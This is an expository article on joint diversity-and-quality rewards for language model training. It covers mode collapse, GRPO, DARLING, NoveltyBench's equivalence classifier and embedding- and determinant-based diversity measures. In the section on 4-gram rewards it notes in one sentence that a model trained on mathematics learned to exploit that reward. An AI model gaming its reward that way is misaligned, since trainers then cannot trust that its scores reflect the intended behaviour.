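# Joint Diversity and Quality Rewards for Open-Ended Text Generation

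## Why training narrows open-ended answers, and the loop that joint rewards change

Joint diversity and quality rewards train language models to give varied answers to questions that have many good ones. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each is rewarded both for its quality and for how much its meaning differs from the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem this method addresses. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to name one online store to check first for a leather wallet. They sampled four answers, and all four were "Amazon".

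That answer is reasonable for one shopper. Repeating it is a nuisance when the same person asks again for another idea, and a bigger problem when a developer uses the model to produce training data. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a smaller Llama model for 10,000 random character descriptions, and more than one in ten characters were named Astrid. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers although many good ones exist.

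### What a program can and cannot check

Much reinforcement learning on language models relies on a verifier, a program or answer key that determines whether an output is correct. For competition mathematics, Li and colleagues used Math-Verify, a software library that returns 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The character descriptions show the limits of this kind of checking. Lanchantin and colleagues wrote a rule that gave 1 to any output in the right data format with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, and 0 to everything else. The rule detects a missing city, but it gives valid descriptions of Astrid and Fatima the same score, and it would still give every description a 1 if all ten thousand characters were named Astrid. A story or a piece of advice doesn't even have a fixed format, and no program can verify that it is good. Trainers therefore fall back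 on a quality score, a number that a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or a language-model judge assigns to each answer.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The training procedure that joint rewards modify is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One step begins with a single prompt. The current model samples a group of answers to it, often eight, and a verifier or reward model gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The procedure then compares each reward with the group's average:

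$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of answer $i$. The update makes every token (a word or a fragment of one) in that answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update.

Older methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate what reward to expect. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that a critic is typically as large as the model itself, and that GRPO avoids needing one by using the group's scores instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO usually needs far more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group. This is convenient for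 rewarding variety, since the answers to compare have already been generated.

Finally, trainers penalize the model for drifting from a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this round of training. They subtract $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far apart their probability distributions are. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeek estimates the divergence as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the ratio of the reference model's probability to the current model's. This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

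### Why a score for each answer alone favours repetition

In an invented example, six of eight answers to the wallet question say Amazon and score 0.8, while two name specialist leather shops and score 0.7. The mean is 0.775, so each Amazon answer is 0.025 above it and each specialist answer is 0.075 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.043, gives advantages of roughly +0.6 and −1.7. The update therefore makes answers that name specialist shops rarer, though plenty of shoppers would have been glad to hear of them. The reward $r_i$ doesn't depend on the other answers, so the sixth Amazon answer gets the same reward as the first.

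Lanchantin and colleagues point out more generally that a model can maximise expected reward by placing all its probability on the best-scoring answer, or on just one answer when several tie for best. Spreading the probability evenly across the tied answers would earn the same expected reward, so the objective does not favour it.

The KL penalty softens this. With it, the best attainable model is

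$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for an answer. Two answers with equal rewards now keep the ratio they had in the reference model. That prevents total collapse, but it also preserves whatever lopsidedness was there: if the reference model gave Amazon ten times the probability of an equally good rival, the trained model will too. And small gaps in score can have enormous effects. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scoring answer by about 2.7. With $\beta$ at 0.01 the same gap multiplies them by about 22,000. Raising $\beta$ is no free fix, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out, because it holds the model close to an original that satisfies human preferences less well.

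The reference model is often narrow already. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which follows the fiction of one model family through four stages of training, cites earlier evidence of this. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces diversity compared with plain fine-tuning on examples, and West and Potts found in 2025 that models without such training beat their aligned versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes part of the narrowing to the penalty itself. The usual form, reverse KL, is "mode-seeking", which means it penalizes a model heavily for producing text that the reference model would almost never write, but only lightly for dropping some of the answers that the reference model would have given. The penalty therefore helps preserve variety,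 but only weakly.

When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on quality alone, the number of semantically different answers it gave on NoveltyBench, a benchmark for variety, fell by about 60%.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, see a deeper problem, which they call the creative paradox. Training a model on a past success makes it more likely to repeat that success, and a repeated idea is no longer new. Their objection also applies to joint rewards, which reinforce particular answers too.

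### How uniform current models are

To measure repetition, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries that real users had put to a chatbot. They measured the similarity of two answers as the cosine between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of the combinations of model and query, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

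Whether a similarity of 0.8 is alarming depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated queries score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using answers shared by Jiang's team. It examines pairs that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them score above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, which still suggests some convergence, but much less than the raw figures do.

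Schaeffer and colleagues also complain that nobody collected human answers to the same prompts. They tried a small pilot themselves but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the crowdworkers' submissions.

Their count of ideas is easier to interpret than a cosine similarity. They collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had another language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Some of this may be faithful imitation, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the figure is closer to a worst case than an average.

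In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), 19 models wrote prompts covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, and 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, wrote 1.13 million poems in response. Each of these 16 models used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The smallest model in the Ministral 3 series used it in 65%, and the series opened 16.8% of its poems with "in twilight's hush".

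Matthews and Hamilton then measured how much of the writing came from the most common 1% of content words, counting each word once per poem. The share was 46% to 62% for the models and 25% for 1,442 human poems from the Poetry Foundation. For pairs of rhyming words, it was 31% to 50% for the models and 12% for the human poets. Published poets are a demanding standard, and the two collections differ hugely in size. A larger collection contains more rare words, which by itself raises the share of the top 1%, so the true gap is probably smaller than it looks.

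The models differ in which words they overuse. Gemma 3 models put "plea" into 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The models have alternatives but seldom use them. Even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models and found two obstacles to making answers more varied by changing how a model samples rather than how it is trained. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a ranked list of candidates. Probability is concentrated on a few valid candidates at the top, which is why GPT-5.5 repeatedly names Valparaíso when asked for a random city. Further down the list, valid candidates are mixed with invalid ones. Raising the temperature, the setting that flattens the probabilities, therefore shifts much of the freed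 probability to invalid candidates. Cutting the list off at some rank either lets invalid candidates in or excludes valid ones.

The experiment measured this by forcing a model to take different candidates in turn, letting it finish each answer, and having a language-model judge decide whether the result was acceptable. The losses compound over a text. If a cutoff discards a tenth of the valid continuations at each of 20 positions, only about 12% of the valid texts can still be generated. But the experiment followed the branches for only three tokens, and the claim about long texts rests on a theorem that assumes similar losses continue.

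Their result also concerns ways of drawing from fixed probabilities, but a new prompt changes those probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, the share of answers the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, and nobody checked quality. Jiang and colleagues favour training as part of the remedy because it would give users variety by default. A provider could do the same by adding a hidden prompt, so the case for training depends on whether it yields more good ideas than a prompt does.

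### From preference pairs to DARLING

The immediate predecessors of joint rewards are preference optimisation methods, which train a model on pairs of answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a "chosen" answer relative to a "rejected" one. Trainers commonly use the highest-scoring answer from a pool as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

Lanchantin and colleagues changed how training pairs are selected in a method called Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO). DivPO first puts answers with quality scores near the top of the pool's range in a good set and those with scores near the bottom in a bad set. It then chooses the most unusual good answer and rejects the most ordinary bad one. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, full of rare words, or judged different by a language model. On the character descriptions, DivPO raised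 the variety of names, cities and occupations by up to 45.6% over DPO. The rule never chooses an unusual bad answer, but it usually doesn't reject one either, because it rejects the most ordinary answer in the bad set.

*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung et al., 2025) keeps the preference pairs but weights them by deviation, which is how far a pair's chosen answer lies from the other answers to the same prompt. Pairs with higher deviation count for more in the loss. The answers come from a labelled dataset, which Albalak and colleagues note is expensive to collect. The dataset also stays fixed while the model changes, so an answer keeps its old weight even after the model begins to overuse it.

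*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada et al., 2025) adds novelty, diversity, surprise and quality to the preference objective. Surprise is the perplexity of an answer under a reference model, which rises as the text becomes less probable. Random characters would score very high on surprise, which is a good reason to include a quality term as well.

Li and colleagues, working mainly at Meta, applied the idea to online reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it has just written. They released their method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), in September 2025, and their paper, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They class DivPO as offline training, which is a little unfair because Lanchantin and colleagues also ran it online and got their best results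 that way. A clearer difference is that DARLING grades every answer in the group, while DivPO keeps only two.

During training, the model samples a group of eight answers to each prompt. A semantic-equivalence classifier, trained to judge whether two answers convey substantially the same content, sorts the group into clusters. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other seven answers outside its cluster. DARLING multiplies this diversity score by a reward model's quality score to get the joint reward. The GRPO update then subtracts the group's mean joint reward from each answer's joint reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. It makes answers above the mean more likely and answers below it less likely.

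## How a classifier decides that two answers say the same thing

DARLING's diversity score depends on which answers the classifier groups together. DARLING rewards the model for rewording if the classifier separates two wordings of "Amazon", and gives a useful suggestion too little credit if the classifier merges two different shops. Counting shared words can't reliably show whether two answers mean the same thing, since "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" differ by one word but make different claims.

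### Mutual entailment

The method of grouping answers by meaning comes from research on how to tell when a language model is unsure. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled several answers to a question and measured their spread with entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of those three strings is 0.94. Merging the two answers that mean Paris gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is. They called the entropy of the merged answers semantic entropy.

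To decide whether two answers mean the same thing and should be merged, the method tests for mutual entailment, which means that each answer follows logically from the other. A fairly small network called DeBERTa reads two texts and labels their relation as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The method runs DeBERTa once in each direction and merges the answers only if both runs return entailment. It also puts the question before each answer, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.

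The method was right 92.7% of the time on 300 hand-labelled samples from one question-answering dataset, and about 95% of the time on 300 from another. At a higher sampling temperature of 1.5, however, many of the answers were nonsensical, and accuracy fell to 61% on 100 hand-checked cases. Such a test could also be less accurate when used in training, because a reward for difference pushes the model towards unusual text.

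Longer answers are also harder to match because one may include details that the other lacks. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct answers about mammals, one of which adds "like humans and dogs". The shorter answer doesn't imply the addition, so mutual entailment separates them. *VISTA* (2026), which groups answers from models that handle both images and text, addresses this by instructing a language model judge to ignore level of detail and consider only whether one answer's core claim covers the other's. This approach is hard to apply to jokes and stories, because a joke has no core claim and one story doesn't follow logically from another.

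### NoveltyBench and its Distinct score

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee et al., 2025) replaced logical entailment with a test of usefulness. It counts two answers as different if and only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, the answers are functionally equivalent. The paper gives the example of two stories with the same plot but different character names. Answers that differ only in style, tone or length are also equivalent.

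The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 of them, covering random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers, creative writing and opinions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Most WildChat requests don't allow several good answers, so the team had GPT-4o select those that do. Its choices matched human labels on 85 of the 100 prompts they checked.

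The researchers then labelled 1,100 pairs of answers as equivalent or different, using 1,000 to train a DeBERTa classifier and 100 to test it. The paper credits one author, Susan Holm, with annotating the classifier's data, but also says that every author helped with data annotation in some way. It doesn't report how often two people agreed on a pair, so the classifier's accuracy may only measure how often it agrees with one person.

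The definition is also awkward because each pair of answers gets a single yes-or-no label, even though the benefit of reading the second answer can depend on which one is read first. Someone who has read a one-line answer may benefit from a longer answer that includes it, but someone who has read the longer answer gains nothing from the short one.

The main text of the paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 79%, and an appendix gives it as 71%, both with an F1 score of 0.811. F1 is twice the number of correctly identified equivalent pairs, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of errors. An accuracy of 79% means 21 errors in 100 pairs, and 45 correctly identified equivalent pairs would then give an F1 of 0.811. With 29 errors, no whole number of pairs gives that score, so the 71% looks like a mistake. If 79% is correct, between 45 and 66 of the test pairs were equivalent.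 Always choosing the more common label would then have scored between 50% and 66%, so the classifier is a real improvement on guessing. It also beat standard measures of text similarity and fine-tuned versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

To turn pairwise labels into clusters, the procedure goes through the answers in order. The first answer starts a cluster. The classifier compares each later answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing cluster, and the answer joins the first cluster where the result is "equivalent". An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one. Distinct is the number of clusters at the end. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt, so their Distinct scores can range from 1 to 10.

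Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times it was asked for the best car to get in 2023. The eight people who answered the same prompt named eight different cars.

Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama in the comparison, had the highest Distinct score, 6.74. Distinct doesn't measure quality, so a weak model whose answers drift off topic can score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report utility, which adds up the quality of the answers that don't repeat an earlier one. It gives later answers less weight because a user may stop asking for more. Llama-3.2-1B scored 2.81 on utility, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.76 despite a lower Distinct score of 5.24.

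Distinct also depends on how the answers are collected. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the diversity of the human writers on the 100 handwritten prompts. A system prompt asking for unique answers helped only slightly. The usual Distinct score comes from ten separate samples, so it measures the variety users get by default and can understate how much variety a model can produce.

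### DARLING's classifier and diversity score

The NoveltyBench classifier accepts at most 512 tokens across both answers, but DARLING's training allows up to 1,024 tokens per answer. Li and colleagues therefore trained a replacement on the same 1,000 labelled pairs, starting from ModernBERT-base and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens. On 100 held-out pairs, the replacement was right 78% of the time, compared with 79% for the original. The difference is one pair, and with so small a test, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

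OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini did worse than both classifiers. Neither OpenAI model had been trained on the labelled pairs, and both were instructed to judge whether the second answer would give the reader substantially new information. The human labellers used a similar but not identical test, so this difference may explain some of the models' errors. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

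ModernBERT receives only the two answers, whereas GPT-4o also received the prompt. The prompt is usually obvious from an answer, but not always. A hero's name hardly matters if the user asks for a story, but it matters most if the user asks for a hero's name and a short scene to show it off. The same two texts could answer either request, and the classifier would have to return the same label both times.

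For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect whether two solutions use different strategies. It agreed with labels from a language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on 89% of 200 held-out examples. Because Llama supplied the labels, this figure isn't comparable with the 78%.

The diversity score of an answer $y_i$ is its average distance from the other answers in a group of $n$:

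$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

The paper contains a small slip at this point. It defines the classifier's output as 1 when two answers are equivalent and then uses that output directly as the distance $d$. Read literally, the formula would give the highest score to the most repeated answer. The worked example makes clear that Li and colleagues mean the complement, with a distance of 0 for equivalent answers and 1 for different ones. Albalak and colleagues read it the same way when they restate the method. If an answer belongs to a cluster of $m$ answers, counting itself, the score is

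$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{n-m}{n-1}$$

In the example from Li and colleagues, a model writes four short jokes about programming. Two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from only two of the other three jokes and scores 2/3. The remaining two each differ from all three others and score 1.

The wallet example from earlier had six Amazon answers and two that named specialist shops. If those two shops are different, each scores 1 and every Amazon answer scores 2/7, or about 0.29. In a group of eight, an answer with only one duplicate scores 6/7, or about 0.86, so the penalty for a single repeat is mild. The score doesn't depend on how the other answers relate to one another. An answer naming a leather shop scores 1 when the other seven all name Amazon, and it also scores 1 when all eight answers are different.

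A group of eight answers contains 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Li and colleagues used 32 prompts per training step for their 8-billion-parameter model, so each step would take 896 comparisons if the classifier checked every pair. Comparing each new answer with one member of each cluster, as NoveltyBench does, takes seven comparisons if all eight answers match and 28 if they all differ. Kuhn and colleagues judged that their own comparisons took little compute relative to generating the answers.

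### When pairwise labels conflict

Clusters make sense only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A classifier that compares one pair at a time doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one answer recommends Fossil, a second recommends Fossil or Bellroy, and a third recommends Bellroy. The second answer could reasonably match both of the others, even though the first and third recommend different shops. Human judgements can have the same problem, because a series of small differences may add up to a large one.

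Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might depend on the order in which answers are compared, though they saw no noticeable problem in practice. The answers they clustered were short and factual, so the classifier's judgments probably rarely conflicted. The rule for resolving conflicts matters more for stories or advice.

Under the NoveltyBench rule, the same pairwise labels can give different Distinct scores for the three wallet answers. If the Fossil answer comes first and the Bellroy answer second, they start separate clusters and the mixed answer joins the Fossil cluster, so Distinct is 2. If the mixed answer comes second instead, it joins the Fossil cluster, and the rule then compares the Bellroy answer with a random member of that cluster. Half the time that member is the mixed answer, so the Bellroy answer joins too and Distinct is 1.

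*VISTA* removes the dependence on order by comparing every pair and putting any answers connected by a chain of matches in the same cluster. But one mistaken match between two clusters merges them entirely. If eight answers really form two clusters of four, there are 16 pairs with one answer in each cluster. If the classifier wrongly matches each of these pairs with a probability of 22%, independently of the others, the chance of no mistaken match is 0.78 to the power of 16, or about 2%, so the two clusters would merge about 98% of the time.

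*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a language model all the answers in one prompt and has it assign each answer a cluster number, rather than label pairs. The cluster numbers can't conflict, but the grouping can still be wrong, and the method hides inconsistencies that pairwise labels would expose.

Li and colleagues write only that equivalent responses "are clustered to form a partition", and don't describe how they handle conflicting labels. Their diversity formula would also work without clusters, by averaging the seven pairwise labels for each answer. The effect of classifier errors is easiest to follow in that version.

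### What a 22% error rate does to the score

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 22% of pairs, and equally often on equivalent pairs and different ones. Let $s$ be the true share of the other answers that differ from a given answer. On average, the classifier labels 78% of those as different, along with 22% of the answers that are really equivalent:

$$\text{observed} = 0.78\,s + 0.22\,(1-s) = 0.22 + 0.56\,s$$

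An answer that every other answer in the group repeats now scores 0.22 on average instead of 0, and a unique answer scores 0.78 instead of 1. The average scores keep the same order, but the gaps between them shrink to 56% of their true size. In the wallet example, the Amazon answers average 0.38 and the specialist shops average 0.78.

Those are averages, and any one score depends on just seven labels. If the errors are also independent, a specialist shop outscores a given Amazon answer about 94% of the time. Labeling errors mostly hide smaller differences. If only two of eight jokes share a pun, a unique joke outscores one of the pair about 52% of the time, ties with it 25% and scores lower 22%. A classifier like this can detect heavy repetition in a group, but it can barely detect a single repeat.

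The published Distinct scores suggest that these assumptions are too pessimistic. If the classifier had a 21% chance of misjudging each pair, independently of the others and whether or not the two answers meant the same, the NoveltyBench procedure would find about 5.4 clusters on average among ten answers that all differed, and about 2.1 among ten that all meant the same. Model averages would then fall roughly between 2.1 and 5.4, but Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Ordinary groups may contain many easy pairs, such as two recommendations of the same car, on which the classifier rarely fails. Its errors may also be correlated.

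Errors concentrated on certain kinds of answers would harm training more than random errors, which partly cancel out over thousands of prompts. For example, the classifier might judge an oddly formatted answer to be different from all seven others every time, and the model could learn to produce more answers like it. If most errors treat equivalent answers as different, the reward encourages the model to paraphrase. We can't tell from accuracy and F1 how many of the 21 errors in the original test were of this type.

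Other methods make errors at similar rates. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared clustering methods with human groupings. Two entailment methods and one embedding method matched the human groupings on roughly 79% to 89% of pairs.

### What makes two stories equivalent

The content that matters is easy to find in a short answer. But two stories of a thousand words each can share some elements, such as plot, setting and characters, and differ in others, such as voice and ending, so any single label leaves out some of these similarities or differences.

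Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, compare stories on very different features from those Zhang and colleagues use. They have a language model sort each story into one of nine genres, three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy) and three tones (humorous, sombre or neutral), and they also compare the names that appear in the stories. The NoveltyBench definition would treat a comic and a sombre telling of the same plot, with different character names, as equivalent, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos would count them as different in both tone and names. Their measure has no category for plot, so it could give little credit to two different plots in the same genre, style and tone. A writer looking for plot ideas would therefore prefer the NoveltyBench definition, though one looking for a voice might prefer theirs.

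An advantage of narrow categories is that people can agree on them. The language model's labels matched human ones 89.86% of the time, close to the 91.63% agreement between humans. Broader judgements are less consistent. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), five people ranked 30 solutions to practical problems by novelty. The reported correlations between two people's rankings ranged from 0.33 to 0.57, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ranking novelty is a different task from judging equivalence, but this disagreement is a reason to doubt that a second reader would reproduce the NoveltyBench labels exactly. Without knowing how often people agree on those pairs, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 22% a better classifier could recover.

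In their evaluation, Li and colleagues let models write up to 4,096 tokens per answer, but they calculated Distinct with the original classifier, which accepts only 512 tokens for both answers combined. If two long stories share that space evenly, the classifier receives about 256 tokens of each, or roughly 200 words, so stories with similar openings could count as equivalent even if they end very differently. DARLING's own classifier can process both stories in full, but it was trained on the same 1,000 labels, and a single accuracy figure for all 100 test pairs doesn't show how well it uses the later parts of long stories.

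Even short answers can be hard to classify as the same or different once they include reasons. After DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered the wallet question with Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons given differ. But the user had asked for one suggestion and no reasoning. The second Bellroy answer would be of little use to a shopper who wanted another brand to consider.

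Quality affects these judgements too. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos asked three people to rate sets of five stories for diversity on a scale from 1 to 5. Stories from their own method averaged 3.87. Those from the preference method of Chung and colleagues averaged 2.95, and scored only 1.79 for quality. The gap in diversity between the two methods was 31% in the human ratings but about 10% by their automatic measure. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that people hesitate to call bad stories diverse, which fits the NoveltyBench idea that a second answer should benefit the reader. Measured by the average distance between embeddings, the poorly written stories were slightly more diverse.

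## Other ways to score difference within a group of answers

DARLING scores diversity by averaging the distances between answers, and a classifier is one way to compute those distances. Training a classifier requires human labels, and it outputs only yes or no for each pair. Other measures avoid one or both of these limits. But the measures vary in which answers they count as different, so the choice of measure affects the kind of variety a model learns.

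### Counting phrases that no other answer uses

The cheapest measure compares wording. Li and colleagues tried it in place of their classifier. They split every answer into 4-grams, which are runs of four consecutive words or word fragments, and scored the answer by the share of its 4-grams that no other answer in the group contains:

$$\text{Div}_{\text{4-gram}}(y_i) = \frac{\text{number of distinct 4-grams found only in } y_i}{\text{total number of 4-grams in } y_i}$$

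The score runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from the text alone, but wording is a poor guide to content in short answers. If a group contained only "Try Amazon first for wallets" and "For wallets, start with Amazon", each answer would score 1 because they share no 4-gram, even though they give the same advice. If the two answers were instead "The first store you should check is Fossil" and the same sentence ending in "Bellroy", they would share four of their five 4-grams, and each would score only 0.2 despite naming a different shop. The one-word answer "Amazon" has no 4-grams, so the formula divides zero by zero.

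Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice, multiplying the quality score by the 4-gram score in one run and by the classifier's score, as in DARLING, in the other. GPT-4o judged that the two models wrote about equally well. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, the 4-gram model won 66.5% of its comparisons and the DARLING model 65.3%. After correction for length, the 4-gram model won 53.8% and the DARLING model 55.2%. On creative writing prompts from another benchmark, the 4-gram model led 71.9% to 68.8%, which was within the margins of error.

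The 4-gram model's answers were less varied than the DARLING model's. On NoveltyBench, with ten samples per prompt, it had a Distinct score of 3.59, compared with 5.49 for the DARLING model and 5.28 for the untrained model. The 4-gram reward prevented some of the collapse that quality-only training causes, but far from all of it. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, the model learned to exploit the 4-gram reward.

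This test somewhat favours DARLING, because the classifiers behind Distinct and DARLING's reward share their training labels, so the benchmark measures nearly the same thing that DARLING was trained for. However, the DARLING model also scored slightly higher on NoveltyBench's count of distinct 4-grams (96.0% against 95.6%), which is close to what the rival model was trained for. The size of the gap in Distinct also depends on the update rule. When both runs divided advantages by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, the Distinct score was 3.35 with the classifier and 2.79 with the rival reward, a gap of about half an answer instead of nearly two.

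### Average and nearest distances between embeddings

Embeddings are less sensitive to rewording than 4-grams are, and an existing embedding model needs no new labels. Albalak and colleagues used one in Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), a method they built for comparison by adapting the preference training of Chung and colleagues. DGRPO keeps DARLING's averaging formula and replaces the classifier's verdict with a capped cosine distance:

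$$d(a,b) = \min(1,\ 1 - \cos\theta_{ab})$$

Here $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between the embeddings of answers $a$ and $b$. Scoring a group of eight answers takes eight runs of the embedding model and 28 quick vector multiplications, while the classifier may need 28 runs. The score is also graded, so two answers that recommend Bellroy for different reasons would earn a little diversity credit from each other, whereas a classifier can only give full credit or none.

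The drawback is that one number covers every way two texts can differ, and nobody can specify which differences the embedding model should count. The useful range can also be narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of different metaphors and found them typically only about 0.29 apart, so a new idea may score little higher than a thorough rewording.

Averaging adds a problem of its own, because an answer can have an exact copy in the group and still score well if it is far from everything else. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes using the nearest neighbour instead. Its method, MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), samples six answers to each prompt, giving the model a different numbered role for each one ("You are role 1" and so on). An answer's diversity score is half its cosine distance to the most similar of the other five:

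$$d(y_i) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - \cos\theta_{ij}}{2}$$

Under this rule a copy scores 0, however unusual the idea, and one extreme outlier can't raise the scores of a cluster of near-identical answers. But the score no longer reflects how common an idea is. Suppose six of eight answers are "Amazon" and two are "Fossil". DARLING gives each Fossil answer 6/7 and each Amazon answer 2/7, which pushes the model towards Fossil. The nearest-neighbour score is 0 for all eight, so it favours neither shop. Real answers usually vary in wording, so their scores would rarely be exactly 0, but the differences in score would reflect wording more than choice of shop.

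After training, MoDA named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, while the untrained Qwen3-8B model named about 18. The numbered roles, quality gate and distance measure together produced that result. The paper's ablations, which change one part of a method to see its effect, vary the roles and the way the two scores combine. None of them replaces the nearest neighbour with the average, so the case for using the nearest neighbour rests on the reasoning above.

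### The determinant as a measure of volume

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), which scores the group of answers as a whole. DQO treats each answer's embedding as an arrow of length 1. Two arrows form the sides of a parallelogram, three form the edges of a slanted box, and larger groups form the same kind of shape in more dimensions. If the arrows point in nearly the same direction, the shape is almost flat and has almost no volume.

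To compute the volume, DQO fills a matrix $L$ with the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. The determinant of $L$ is the square of the volume. For two answers with cosine similarity $c$, the determinant is $1 - c^2$, so a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19 and a similarity of 0.3 gives 0.91.

The training objective uses the logarithm of the determinant, which causes trouble when two answers are identical. The volume is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Chen and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and use

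$$\log \det(L + I)$$

For a group of four this runs from 1.61, when all four embeddings are identical, to 2.77, when all four are at right angles.

Their main argument against averaging pairwise distances is that a model can score well by splitting its answers into two tight clusters a long way apart. Four invented answers show how this happens. Suppose two have the same embedding and the other two have exactly the opposite one. Each answer is at distance 0 from its copy and 2 from each of the others, so its mean distance is 4/3, or 1.33. Four embeddings at right angles to one another have a mean distance of only 1.00, although they contain four ideas instead of two. The determinant measure ranks these two groups the other way round:

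| Group of four answers | Mean cosine distance | Mean, each distance capped at 1 (DGRPO) | Nearest neighbour (MoDA) | log det(L + I) (DQO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Two opposite pairs of duplicates | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Four answers at right angles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.77 |
| Two pairs of duplicates, similarity 0.1 between pairs | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.19 |
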